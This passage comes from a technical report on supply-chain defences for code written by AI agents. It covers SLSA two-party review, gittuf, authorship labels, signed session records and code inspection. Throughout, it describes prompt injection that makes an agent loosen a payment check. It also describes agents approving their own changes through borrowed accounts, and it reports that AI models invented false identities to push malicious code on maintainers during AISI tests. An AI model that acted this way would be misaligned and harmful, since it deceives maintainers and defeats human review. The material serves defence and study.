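The two-party rule at level 4 has several conditions that matter for agents:

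- A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. No AI reviewer can be one, however good it is.
- Either the uploader and the reviewer are two different trusted persons, or two different trusted persons review the change.
- The approval must apply to the final revision. Anything added during the review needs review too.
- The service must show reviewers clearly what would result from accepting the change.

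Agents make the rule about final revisions harder to follow because they often respond to a reviewer's comment by pushing more commits within minutes. On a public project, a stranger may have written that comment. GitHub has an optional setting that cancels earlier approvals when new commits arrive. Without it, an agent could add lines to a change that people have already approved.

None of SLSA's four source levels requires a record of whether a person or a program wrote the code. The service must attribute activity to authenticated identities, but an agent using a developer's login is recorded as that developer. The payments company could therefore hold level 4, with every entry in its source provenance correct, and still have no record that an agent wrote the change.

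### Enforcing the rules without trusting the host

Source provenance is the hosting service's record of events. Customers who rely on it trust that service, much as they trust the build platform when they rely on build provenance. An intruder who controlled the service could alter anything in the record.

gittuf is an open-source tool that removes most of this dependence, and SLSA mentions it as one way to manage developers' keys and protect branches. It borrows its structure from The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updates that can survive the theft of some of its keys. gittuf keeps its rules and records inside the Git repository, so every full copy can include them:

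1. The project's owners sign a root file that lists their keys and states how many of them must agree to change it.
2. They sign a policy that says which keys may change which branches, tags or files, and how many approvals a change needs.
3. A reviewer approves a change by signing a statement that names the branch, its present state and the content that would result from the merge.
4. Whoever moves the branch signs an entry in a log. The entry gives the branch and its new revision, and a hash links it to the previous entry.
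5. Anyone with a copy of the repository can go through the log from the beginning and check each entry against the policy in force at the time.

Suppose the payments company requires signatures from two keys before main can change, and an intruder at the hosting service moves main to their own commit. The next developer to fetch the repository and run the check will find either no log entry for the move or an entry without the required signatures. The intruder can still delete the repository or serve an old copy, but can't make an unapproved change pass the check.

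gittuf's rules can also apply to individual files. A project could require a named engineer's key for any change to AGENTS.md or the release workflows, which addresses the problem of instruction files that nobody reads closely.

GNU Guix, a package manager, has used a simpler version of the idea for years. Developers sign every commit to its package collection, a file in the repository lists the authorised keys, and the user's machine checks the signatures during an update. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) notes that Homebrew also updated from a Git repository on GitHub, but with no particular mechanism for authenticating the copy. The drawback of Guix's method is that users have to download the complete repository.

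gittuf has costs of its own. Users need the correct root keys to begin with, and reviewers have to sign their approvals instead of clicking a button on a web page. A project can install an app that turns GitHub approvals into signed statements, but then it is trusting GitHub and the app again.

The gittuf system moves trust from the hosting service to the developers' keys, which often sit on the same laptops as the agents. An agent that can use a developer's key can sign a log entry or an approval, and everyone who checks the repository will accept it.

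### Three ways to apply the two-party rule

How level 4 applies to an agent's change depends heavily on whose account the agent used. The table compares three arrangements for the same change to the retry code.

| Arrangement | Uploader on record | Approver | Meets level 4? | People who had to act on the finished change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits as the developer | Developer | Colleague | Yes | One |
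| The agent has its own account | Agent | The developer who made the request | No | One |
| The agent is a trusted robot | Agent | Nobody | Yes, by exception | None |

When the agent commits as the developer and a colleague approves the change, the record shows two trusted persons, but the hosting service can't detect whether the developer read the code before the agent pushed it. If the developer did, two people agreed to the change. If the developer only saw that the tests had passed, the colleague was the first person to read the code and may have assumed that the developer understood it.

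When the agent has its own account and the person who requested the change approves it, only one trusted person has agreed to the change. The request doesn't count as a second agreement, because SLSA requires people to agree to the final revision and the request came before any code existed. A common GitHub setting that requires one approval would still allow this change to be merged if the agent runs as an ordinary app. GitHub stops authors from approving their own pull requests, but the requester can approve this one because GitHub treats the app as its author.

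The first two arrangements involve the same amount of human attention, but only the one that hides the agent meets level 4. A team that gives its agent an account needs another reviewer for every change, which it could avoid by letting the agent commit under a developer's name. Unless an organisation corrects for this, its rule gives teams a reason to choose the practice that makes agents' work hardest to trace.

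One correction is to treat every agent-written change as having no human uploader, whichever account it came from, and to require two approvals. But the organisation would have to know which changes agents wrote, and commits are a poor guide because developers can switch off the marks that agents leave. Requiring two people other than the uploader to approve every change avoids this problem, but it adds considerably to review, which is already a bottleneck at companies that use agents heavily. A reasonable compromise is to apply that rule only to sensitive files, such as payment rules, login code and release workflows.

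It is less clear whether the requester should be one of the two reviewers. GitHub's restriction on Copilot treats the requester as a kind of author, which makes sense if the danger is a dishonest employee who directs an agent and then approves its work. If the danger is a manipulated agent, the requester is well placed to catch it, because they know what they asked for and can notice that a change to the retry code has also changed the rule on where payments may go. SLSA would accept the requester and a colleague as the two reviewers, which offers some protection against both dangers. Under GitHub's restriction, a Copilot change would need two people other than the requester to reach level 4, so a team of two could never reach that level.

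### Can an agent be a trusted robot?

Under the third arrangement, nobody has to read the change. SLSA lets an organisation give a trusted robot a permanent exception to a policy, for example so that it can merge changes without two-person review. A trusted robot is automation that the organisation has authorised "to act in explicitly defined contexts" and whose "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced". SLSA's examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories.

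AsyncAPI's bot account failed that test when attackers took over its identity by stealing its token. The harder case is an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's text even though its token is safe and nobody has altered its program.

On a narrow reading, such an agent can qualify, because the definition covers only identity and codebase. The agent meets it if the account's credentials are secure and no one person can change the program, its standing instructions or the choice of model. The text the agent reads is input, not part of its codebase. Dependabot also depends on input from strangers, since anyone who publishes a new version of a package, even a malicious one, can cause it to propose an update. Publishing that version does not influence Dependabot's codebase. SLSA names Dependabot as an example, so it evidently accepts robots that react to what outsiders do.

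A broader interpretation starts from the purpose of level 4, which SLSA intends for organisations that want protection from "unilateral changes that would subvert their intent". Controlling an ordinary robot's code is enough for that purpose because the code limits what the robot can do. A package's publisher can make Dependabot change a version number but can't make it rewrite the payment rules. An agent's code doesn't set such limits. Someone who plants the right sentence in a web page can determine which lines the agent writes, which is roughly the power they would get by editing an ordinary robot's code. On this interpretation, text that an agent may obey is part of its codebase while the agent reads it, and a stranger acting alone can influence that text.

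The narrow reading fits the words better. "Codebase" normally means source code, and the definition could have used "behaviour" if that was the intended meaning. An earlier SLSA working draft defined a trusted robot differently, as automation with "an authentic identity" that the organisation has authorised to propose or approve changes. The stricter final wording suggests a concern about someone taking control of a robot, though it doesn't show that the definition was written with language models in mind. Another SLSA draft lists the guidance on trusted robots as still needing refinement.

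The broader reading is safer for security decisions, because the narrow one would allow level 4 to cover a change that one outsider caused and no person saw. Even the narrow reading excludes many agents in use today. A project's AGENTS.md and an agent's installed skills direct the agent's work as much as its program does, so they are in practice part of its codebase. If one developer can change them without review, that developer can unilaterally influence the codebase.

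An organisation that wants unattended merges can instead let the agent propose updates and have a small conventional program merge only those that change nothing except version numbers in a particular file. The program is then the trusted robot. It doesn't follow instructions in the text it checks, and two people can review its code. A planted instruction might still make the agent choose a bad version, but it could no longer get a change to the payment rules merged unattended.

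Customers would have trouble finding out about any of this, because a level 4 verification summary looks the same whether two people read the latest change or a robot merged it under an exception. SLSA lets organisations add their own properties to the summary, with names beginning `ORG_SOURCE_`. A supplier could use one to declare that no language model holds an exception, but customers would need to look for it and know what it means.

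### Labels for AI-written code

Some projects ask contributors to say when an AI helped. Under the Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants, contributors should add a line to the commit message of the form `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`, optionally followed by any specialised analysis tools they used. AI agents must not add a `Signed-off-by` line. That line is plain text, not a cryptographic signature, and the contributor uses it to certify under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code.

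The kernel's reason for the ban is that only a human can legally make that certification. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Maintainers then have someone to question, but a developer who misses a planted flaw will still sign off in good faith, as the developer at the payments company would have done.

Fedora's policy, adopted in October 2025, makes contributors accountable for everything they submit. It requires them to disclose when a significant part of a contribution is unchanged tool output, and recommends doing so with an `Assisted-by` line. Reviewers may use AI, but it may not make the sole or final judgment on a contribution. This is consistent with SLSA's requirement that trusted persons be human.

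These labels depend on the contributor's cooperation. At a conference in June 2025, Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer, disclosed that a language model had written all of a patch that Linux had already merged under his name. He had reviewed and tested it, and the kernel had no labelling rule at the time, but the maintainer who accepted the patch hadn't known that a model wrote it. If an experienced colleague couldn't tell from the code, a project is unlikely to detect contributors who deliberately leave the label out. RedMonk's very low count of provably AI-written commits also suggests that unlabelled AI-written code is hard to identify.

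Labels can also be lost by accident. Many projects "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into a single new one. The person who merges can edit the message and may delete an `Assisted-by` line while tidying it. The original commits' signatures don't carry over, and when the squash happens on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the new commit itself. A signature protects a label from later changes because it covers the whole message, but it can't show that the label was accurate or that a missing label should have been there.

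Labels are still useful when people have no reason to hide anything. If a vendor discovered that one version of its model had a planted flaw, kernel maintainers could search the `Assisted-by` lines for that version and check those commits first. A project should be careful about reviewing labelled changes more strictly or slowly, since contributors can avoid both by omitting the label.

### Two accounts need not be two people

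The two-party rule also assumes that different accounts belong to different people. In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to approve it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

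OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also used false identities to deceive developers while attacking open-source projects, though only in simulations, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The model carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

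These figures don't measure how often a coding agent at an ordinary company would behave this way. AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters in both evaluations. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an AISI evaluation in which such behaviour appeared in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 0.4% when they prohibited it. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, which may have affected its behaviour. The evidence does show that current models can invent several people and use them to get code accepted, without any instruction to deceive.

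The real maintainer refused Mythos 5's change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Willison points out that one of the false identities claimed to have reviewed the code. Under SLSA's rules that review would not have counted, because only people the organisation has authorised can approve a change. An invented reviewer can still influence a tired maintainer, because someone else appears to have checked the code.

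A false identity becomes more dangerous if the project eventually authorises it. Open-source projects often promote helpful strangers whom nobody has met, and that is how Jia Tan became a maintainer of xz. An agent could maintain several false identities with far less effort than a person. If a project promoted two of them, the agent could propose a change under one and approve it under the other, and the source provenance would show two trusted persons.

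Inside a company, accounts usually belong to real employees, but an agent may be able to act through more than one account. For example, an agent with its own account might run on a developer's laptop where GitHub's command-line tool is logged in as the developer. If the agent follows instructions planted in text it reads, it can open a pull request under its own account and approve it under the developer's. A similar problem can arise when two developers both delegate their work. One developer's agent writes the change, and the other's agent approves it from that developer's account, without either developer opening it.

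The most useful defence is to keep agents from being able to approve changes. A company can require a fresh login with a passkey or hardware key for each approval of a sensitive change, or have people approve from a device on which no agent runs. GitHub also has a setting that stops automated workflows from approving pull requests. SLSA is considering a ban on bearer tokens, credentials that work for whoever holds them, in a future version, which would make a borrowed or stolen login harder to use. All of these measures establish that a person was present for the approval, but they don't show how often people find malicious code when they review it.

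Companies can tie each account to an employee they have met, but this is much harder for open-source projects. Debian has long asked prospective developers to have an existing developer check their identity and sign their key, usually in person. This process is slow and excludes some people who live far from other developers or need to remain anonymous. It would make it very difficult for one agent to obtain two Debian developer identities, but it can't prevent a developer from letting an agent use their key afterwards.

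## Recording what the assistant read and did

Separate accounts would show the payments company which commits its agents made after someone planted the web page, but not which agents had opened the page. To identify those agents, the company needs session records of what each one read and did.

### What a useful record holds

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a detailed format to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. It lists messages, tool calls, tool results, visible reasoning and system events in order, along with the model and the program that ran it. The February version has no dedicated field for an agent's standing instructions or for the name of the person who made the request, though implementers can add their own. The payments company would want both:

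| Part of the session | What the record keeps |
|---|---|
| Start | Model and version, agent program and version, starting commit |
| Instructions | Hashes of the vendor's instructions, AGENTS.md and every loaded skill |
| Request | The developer's account and the exact request |
| Step 14, open a web page | The address, the time, and the text returned with its hash |
| Step 20, edit the retry code | Hashes of the tool's input and output |
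| Step 23, edit the rule on where payments may go | Hashes of the tool's input and output |
| End | The hash of the resulting files |

The record needs a copy of any outside text that the company doesn't already store. A hash is enough for AGENTS.md, because the repository keeps every version of it. But the owner of the web page can change its text the next day, and a hash would then show only that the page had changed.

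The request is the best evidence of what the developer wanted. The TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, a tool that turns a request into a specification with machine-checkable acceptance criteria before writing any code. It also signs a record of the work and the human approvals. A reviewer at the payments company could compare the change with a specification like this and ask why step 23 happened.

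### Tying the record to a commit

A hash chain protects the order and content of the entries. Let eᵢ be the i-th entry, sᵢ a random value stored with it, H a hash function and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data. Starting from a fixed h₀, the recorder computes

`hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(sᵢ ‖ eᵢ))`

Altering, removing or reordering an entry changes every later value, including the last, hₙ. But the record's keeper can recompute the whole chain after editing it, or cut off the end. The recorder therefore has to sign hₙ and place it somewhere the keeper can't change, such as a public log. Birkholz and colleagues warn that nobody can detect changes made before signing.

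The record and the commit message can't each contain the other's hash, because each hash would depend on the other. Git also computes a separate hash for the snapshot of files, which doesn't cover the message, so the record can end with that hash and the commit message can then carry hₙ. A signature on the commit covers both hashes. Alternatively, the recorder can leave the commit unchanged and sign an attestation that names the commit and hₙ.

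Squashing a pull request can break either link, and it can also lose an authorship label. agentdiff, an open-source tool, gives each record its own identifier so that the record survives the squash, but something still has to connect the record to the new commit. Marques proposes a stronger check in which the signing service fetches the change from the code host and computes the hash itself. If the caller supplies the hash instead, his format labels the signature an observation.

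### Line-by-line authorship

The simplest proposals record authorship and leave out most of the session. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of the Cursor code editor, marks ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A record can also name the model and link to the conversation. For the payments change, the record would show that an agent wrote both the retry code and the loosened check. The investigator would see the web page only if the linked conversation still existed and they could open it.

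Agent Trace has no signature field, and a valid record can omit both the model and the commit. Anyone who can edit the file can change the attribution. The optional hashes on line ranges don't prevent this, since the specification's example uses MurmurHash3, a fast function for finding moved code that doesn't protect against deliberate forgery. agentdiff signs records in this format. It needs no server, so an agent on the same machine may be able to access the signing key unless something blocks it.

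### Receipts for tool calls

Other developers have built software that signs a receipt for each tool call. One example, protect-mcp, is the reference implementation of a format that Farley has submitted as an Internet-Draft. Each receipt contains the name of the called tool, hashes of the input and output, the policy in force, the decision to allow or deny the call, and the hash of the previous receipt. Denied calls also get receipts, so an investigator can see, for example, that an agent tried to publish a package and was blocked.

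The tool's developers asked in SLSA's issue tracker whether SLSA should recognise agent hosts, the programs that run agents, as build platforms. They argued that their receipts already met build levels 1 and 2, and that a key locked in a hardware chip would bring them to level 3. The level 3 claim is weak because a chip can stop an attacker from copying the key, but it will still sign false receipts if the software using it is compromised. Level 3 also requires isolation between builds, which a chip doesn't provide. In *Clarification for completeness of builder ID*, arewm (2024) points out that `builder.id` is meant to determine the build level by itself, so verifiers would have to trust the whole agent host, which may be a developer's laptop.

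In a separate proposal in the same tracker, *Proposal*, razashariff suggests grading the agent itself on four levels, from an agent of unknown origin to one whose code, tools, model and configuration all have level 3 provenance. These levels would help a company check that it was running the agent it intended to. The agent that read the planted page could still have reached the highest level, because nobody had tampered with its parts.

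SLSA's tracker marks that proposal "Done", with no milestone. A more practical result of the discussion is a draft by SLSA project member arewm, which adapts SLSA provenance to commits made by agents. It covers the agent's configuration, any helper agents, and the network, file and process activity that the operating system observed. arewm objected to copying receipts into this provenance because a different identity produces them. In *docs(agent-commit/v0.2): document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern*, tomjwxf (2026) accepted the point and documented the alternative, which is to include only the receipts' hash and location in the provenance. A verifier then checks the two signatures separately. According to tomjwxf, the pattern went into version 0.3 of arewm's draft.

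arewm's separation makes it clear whom the verifier is trusting. In tomjwxf's example, a supervisor in the agent's host signs the receipts with a key that the agent's process can't access. A manipulated agent then can't forge receipts, though whoever administers the machine still can. Patchwork, a tool for auditing agent sessions, has a more basic weakness in version 0.6.9, which signs with a shared secret. Anyone able to check its signature could also have made it, so its developers plan to move to public keys. xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, adds an optional second signature from the party that made the call, so a forger would need both parties' keys or their cooperation.

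A receipt also covers only the calls that pass through the signing software. *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes comparing an agent's own log with one from the Linux kernel, which handles each program start, file access and network connection. If a connection appears in the kernel's log but not in the agent's, something is wrong. This check can't cover web searches that a vendor runs on its own servers, because the developer's machine connects only to the vendor. Only the vendor can then confirm which pages the model received.

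### What trusted hardware adds

Some processors can protect a program from the administrator of the machine it runs on. The processor encrypts the program's memory, computes a hash of the software loaded at the start, and signs that hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the recording software creates its own signing key inside the protected memory, the processor can sign the public key along with the hash. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer then knows which software signed the session record.

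In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took over TRACE, a specification for this kind of evidence. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the foundation. A TRACE record binds together the runtime environment, software, policies, data classifications and tool use. TRACE is mainly meant to prove that agents handle sensitive data according to policy, so a software company would still need to connect the record to a commit.

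With trusted hardware, the verifier doesn't have to trust the machine's administrator, but must trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and the chip to withstand attack. TEE.fail, a 2025 attack, extracted such keys from Intel server hardware using a device attached to its memory. The verifier must also know the correct hash for the recording software and have reason to believe that this software records everything. If the model runs elsewhere, the hardware can show what the agent sent and received but not how the vendor's model produced the reply. The administrator may also be able to delete records, even without being able to forge them.

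### An anchored log

Public logs guard against later deletion and rewriting. Santos built a system that stores each prompt and change on a file-sharing network and writes their hash to a blockchain (*EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, 2026). Outsiders can then check that an entry existed by a certain time and that nobody has reordered or replaced it. They can also check which key submitted it.

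Santos acknowledges that the operator can invent an entry before submitting it, and the blockchain would preserve a false prompt just as it would a true one. He says the blockchain turns undetectable tampering into detectable fabrication. That seems too generous, because an operator who lies from the start leaves nothing in the log for an outsider to detect. He suggests signing the data where it originates, which again raises the question of who controls the recorder.

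In the trial, the live system held only 14 entries on a test network, and no outside AI assistant had ever used the blockchain version. Santos estimates a cost of $18 to $35 per 10,000 entries, although at the test network's prices the last entry alone would have cost about 30 cents. He recommends Sigstore's Rekor, which is free and more mature, for users who need only timestamps. Rekor would suit the payments company, since publishing only hₙ would commit it to the record without revealing the contents.

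| Record | Who signs | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Trace | Nobody, unless a tool adds a signature | Anyone who can edit the file |
| Tool-call receipts | Software in the agent's host | The machine's administrator, or an agent that reaches the key |
| Hardware-backed record | Software in a protected area of the processor | The author of that software, or someone who breaks the chip |
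| Anchored log | The operator | The operator, before submitting the entry |

### Watermarks in the code

A watermark puts evidence of AI authorship into the code itself. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) uses a secret key to select a set of letters, then prompts the model to begin variable names and comments with them. A detector that knows the key tests whether those letters appear more often than expected by chance. On two sets of short Python problems, it found more than 90% of watermarked programs in most configurations, while wrongly flagging 1% to 5% of unwatermarked ones. About 90% of the watermarked programs worked correctly. Most other watermarking schemes need access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have.

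Editing easily damages such marks. Suresh and colleagues found that renaming variables or inserting code that never runs could erase the watermarks they tested without changing what the programs did (*Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, 2024). PromptMark's signal is entirely in names and comments, so renaming should weaken it too. Even an intact watermark would contain no information about the web page.

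### Exposure is not influence

Suppose the payments company has a complete and accurate record. It shows that the agent opened the page at step 14, that the page contained planted instructions, and that the agent loosened the payment check at step 23. This doesn't prove that the instructions caused the edit. A failing test or an old comment in the code could have led the agent to make the same change, and other agents may have read the page and ignored the instructions.

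The model's visible reasoning might settle the matter, for example if it repeats the planted instruction just before the edit. But the instruction's absence from that reasoning would prove little. In their August revision, Birkholz and colleagues note that visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced an action. Some vendors also encrypt the visible reasoning, so an investigator would need the vendor's help to read it.

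Investigators could get better evidence from an experiment, by replaying the session 20 times with the page as it was and 20 times with only the planted sentences removed. If the agent loosened the check in 15 of the first group and none of the second, that would clearly show that the planted text makes the edit more likely. Like any replay, this needs the full record and the same model. It also takes 40 runs for each suspicious change, so it suits an investigation better than a daily check.

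The company can begin responding to an incident before it knows what led to it, because it has to reverse the loosened check whatever the cause. Knowing the cause helps it decide which other changes to suspect, but it can start that search knowing only what the assistant was exposed to.

### Marking changes made after exposure

A company can use the same information before anything goes wrong. It first decides which sources it trusts, perhaps its own reviewed code and internal documentation. Once an agent reads anything else, the recorder marks the session and every later edit as exposed. In the payments session, it would mark both edits, because they came after step 14, but not an edit made at step 10.

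The mark has to follow text as well as sessions. If an exposed agent writes notes or a summary that another agent later reads, the second agent's session is exposed too, because a planted instruction can survive even in a summary. Applying this rule strictly would soon mark almost everything, since new sessions read code that exposed sessions wrote. A company could remove the mark when a human reviews the code before merging, but it would then be relying again on the reviewer to notice the planted change.

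Coding agents look things up constantly, so a mark showing that a session read outside text may be too common to help. If 95 of every 100 sessions carry it, it barely narrows down which changes to review. The mark is more useful if it records the kind of source, since an issue that anyone can write deserves more suspicion than a library's official manual. Combining it with the list of changed files also helps, because few sessions should both read a stranger's text and edit the payment rules.

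The absence of a mark shows that the agent read nothing from outside the trusted sources during the session, but only if the record is complete. Even then, the model could have a flaw from its training, or a trusted source could be compromised.

### Finding every affected commit

Session records are most clearly useful after an incident. In the Friday investigation of the planted page, the payments company could proceed as follows:

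1. Search the records for the page's address, the hash of its text and any distinctive phrases. The address alone would miss copies on other sites, and the hash would miss altered versions.
2. List the sessions that received the text and the commits they produced.
3. Add later sessions that read notes or instruction files written by the first group.
4. Use build provenance to find every release whose source includes one of those commits, and deployment records to find where those releases are running.

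If 30 of the week's 2,000 sessions had opened the page, engineers could begin with those 30. They would also have to examine agent-written commits with no record, because a manipulated agent or a careless developer might have switched the recorder off.

The search depends on a reliable link from each session to its commits. *Co-authored-by is a lie* describes a simple link that puts the same session identifier in the commit message and in the ticket that requested the work. Birkholz and colleagues warn that malicious prompts preserved in a record may take effect when an AI system processes it, so investigators should be careful about giving the search to another agent.

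### Secrets, storage and adoption

A full session record may contain sensitive material, such as passwords from configuration files, customer data from a database query and remarks the developer typed in frustration. Birkholz and colleagues recommend limiting who can read the records and using rules to remove common kinds of secrets. They also suggest keeping records for at least 12 months, which may conflict with privacy rules that require earlier deletion.

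The company can delete an entry and its random value from the hash chain but keep the inner hash, H(sᵢ ‖ eᵢ), so that the rest of the chain still verifies. If the hash did not include a random value, someone could guess a short secret, such as a four-digit code, by hashing every possibility. Slides for an IETF meeting recommend a separate record for each tool call when people expect to remove or share only parts of a session. Public storage makes deletion much harder. Santos acknowledges that files on his public network are practically impossible to erase, which conflicts with the right to erasure in European and Brazilian law.

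Storage should be affordable. If each session took 2 megabytes, even a company with 17,000 sessions a day would add only about 12 terabytes a year. It is harder to protect the records and to persuade developers to accept that their employer keeps them.

Adoption is at an early stage. In April 2026, Thoughtworks placed the Agent Trace format in its "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams (*Agent Trace*, 2026). Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Evidence Chains*, describes a growing number of competing drafts for signed receipts and proposes another to combine them. gitvow, which puts a session identifier in each commit message and keeps the transcript out of the repository, supports only Claude Code and has had one small internal trial.

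A company can search its own records without a common standard, and can start with a private log and an identifier in each commit message. But its customers would need a format their tools can read and a signer they have reason to trust, and few suppliers will want to show them the full sessions.

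## Inspecting the change itself

The payments company's session records can show that its agent opened the planted page, and its signatures can show who approved the result. Neither shows whether the new code does what it should. A person or a program has to examine the code, and the company has six ways to do that.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
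| Human review | The changed lines, their description and the reviewer's knowledge of the system | Comments, and approval or refusal | Small flaws in long changes, and flaws that depend on code elsewhere |
| Static analysis | Source code and a set of rules | Lines that match a dangerous pattern | Missing checks and wrong business rules |
| Tests | The program, chosen inputs and expected results | Pass or fail | Anything no test exercises |
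| Isolated run | The program, in a monitored sandbox | Files opened, programs started, connections made | Harm done through normal operations, or harm that waits for a trigger |
| Comparison with the request | The change and the original request | Edits the request doesn't explain | Harm inside the edits it does explain |
| Review by a second AI | The change, usually with access to the repository | Suspected flaws, with explanations | Flaws spread over several places, and flaws with a plausible excuse |

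### Human review

Most reviewers are not looking for attacks. *SeRe* (2026) cites research on the Chromium browser project in which only 1% of review comments concerned security. An experiment described in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) suggests that reviewers miss vulnerabilities partly because they aren't looking for them. Several developers missed a common and easily spotted vulnerability, but when the researchers told other developers that the change contained one, many found it.

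Telling reviewers to look for security problems also helps. In the experiment reported in *Less is More* (2022), developers given that instruction found more vulnerabilities. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the change, made no further difference. So the payments company could improve its reviews a little by adding that one-sentence instruction to its review form, but a longer form probably wouldn't help much more.

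*SeRe* also cites an analysis of 3,126 open-source projects, in which thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities but the number of reviewers had little effect. This is a correlation, and riskier projects may assign more reviewers. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the two-party rule, which two cursory reviews can satisfy.

AI-written code quickly uses up the time available for thorough review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a guideline of reviewing at most 200 lines an hour and evidence that reviewers find fewer defects in large changes. Suppose a company receives 10,000 changes a week, averaging 100 lines each. Reviewing them at 200 lines an hour would take 5,000 hours, or 125 people working full time.

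Companies are unlikely to hire enough reviewers to keep up with AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests merged hardly changed. The researchers interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review becomes lenient or automatic. The rate could also have held steady because reviewers started to skim under the heavier load.

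In the interviews and survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers linked fatigue and shallow or missed reviews to a high volume of code to review and to authors who take little responsibility for AI-written code. One developer described an "insidious" change whose problem the team noticed only after merging it. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI-written pull requests from newcomers at least a minor issue, including 25.9% who called them a major problem. These reports don't show how many planted flaws tired reviewers miss, and most of the recent experiments that count such flaws have tested models instead of people.

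### Rules, tests and sandboxes

A static analyser applies the same rules to every change, and misleading comments in the code don't affect its warnings. But it can only find flaws that somebody has written a rule for. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL, GitHub's widely used analyser, on 21 malicious changes of kinds that its extended security rules cover. CodeQL found none of the planted or residual flaws and raised one serious warning about something else. Using several analysers together finds more flaws, but in one study cited in *SeRe*, 76% of the combined warnings were irrelevant.

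A general-purpose CodeQL rule can't specify where the payments company's money is allowed to go. But the company could write its own rule that raises a warning whenever a change touches the function that decides this. Although the rule can't determine whether the edit is harmful, it makes sure that a person looks at the relevant ten lines.

Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, built 208 working attacks on ten open-source projects, most of them Python web software, and kept only attacks that left the projects' relevant tests passing. Because of this selection, the collection can't show how often tests catch an attack, but it does show that a change can pass every relevant test and still contain a working attack. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) makes the same point about bug fixes written by AI agents, and cites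 evidence that others can lead such agents to write exploitable changes that still pass the tests.

Tests are weaker still if the agent that wrote the code also wrote them, because a manipulated agent can leave out the one test that matters. A missing test can itself be a clue. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI attackers hide exploitable bugs in maintenance work on 14 open-source libraries and had AI reviewers look for them. Some attacks imitated a real bug fix. Imitations that dropped the real fix's test got past the two Claude reviewers 34% and 36% of the time, compared with 5% and 2% for those that kept every line of it. Most of the attacks without the test were also incomplete fixes, so the missing test alone may not explain the difference. Even so, asking why a bug fix has no test takes little effort.

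The payments company's best test would attempt a transfer to an unapproved account and pass only if the transfer was refused. It would have failed as soon as the agent loosened the check, provided the agent couldn't edit the test unnoticed.

Dynamic analysis, which runs the code in isolation, suits harm that shows up as unusual behavior. For example, a monitor can notice a program that reads credential files and contacts an unknown server, as the ChainDrop worm did. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a study of malicious Python packages, cites a system that reached 95.99% accuracy by watching what packages do when they run. The loosened payment check would look normal in a sandbox, because the program is supposed to send payments. Malware can also stay inactive until a certain date, or until it is running on a release machine.

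### Comparing the change with the request

Anyone who knows the developer asked only for retries can see, without understanding either piece of code, that the edit to the payment rule doesn't belong. A simple program could catch some such cases by comparing the list of changed files with the part of the system the request concerns.

A reviewer has to compare the change with the original request, not with the description attached to the change. The agent usually writes that description, and a manipulated agent may describe the loosened check as necessary for retries. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) recommends listing everything a description asserts, then testing each assertion against the changed lines, the surrounding code, the tests and the history. In the paper's results, AI reviewers often caught a description that mentioned tests the change didn't contain, since the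 list of files was enough to refute it. They did worse with claims about things outside the repository, such as an earlier approval. A reviewer who can't confirm such a claim should disregard it or ask the person named.

Comparing a change with the request behind it also requires a request that is trustworthy and specific. If the task came from a public issue, a stranger may have asked for the harmful change. Almost any edit would fit a request to "clean up the payments code". The comparison also doesn't help when the harm is in the code that was requested. If an agent asked to add payment retries writes code that sometimes pays twice, every changed line is still in the expected place.

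### What AI reviewers find

A second AI can read every change in full and doesn't get tired. How much it finds depends heavily on what it is looking for. In several large experiments published in the second half of 2026, detection rates ranged from under 20% to over 90%.

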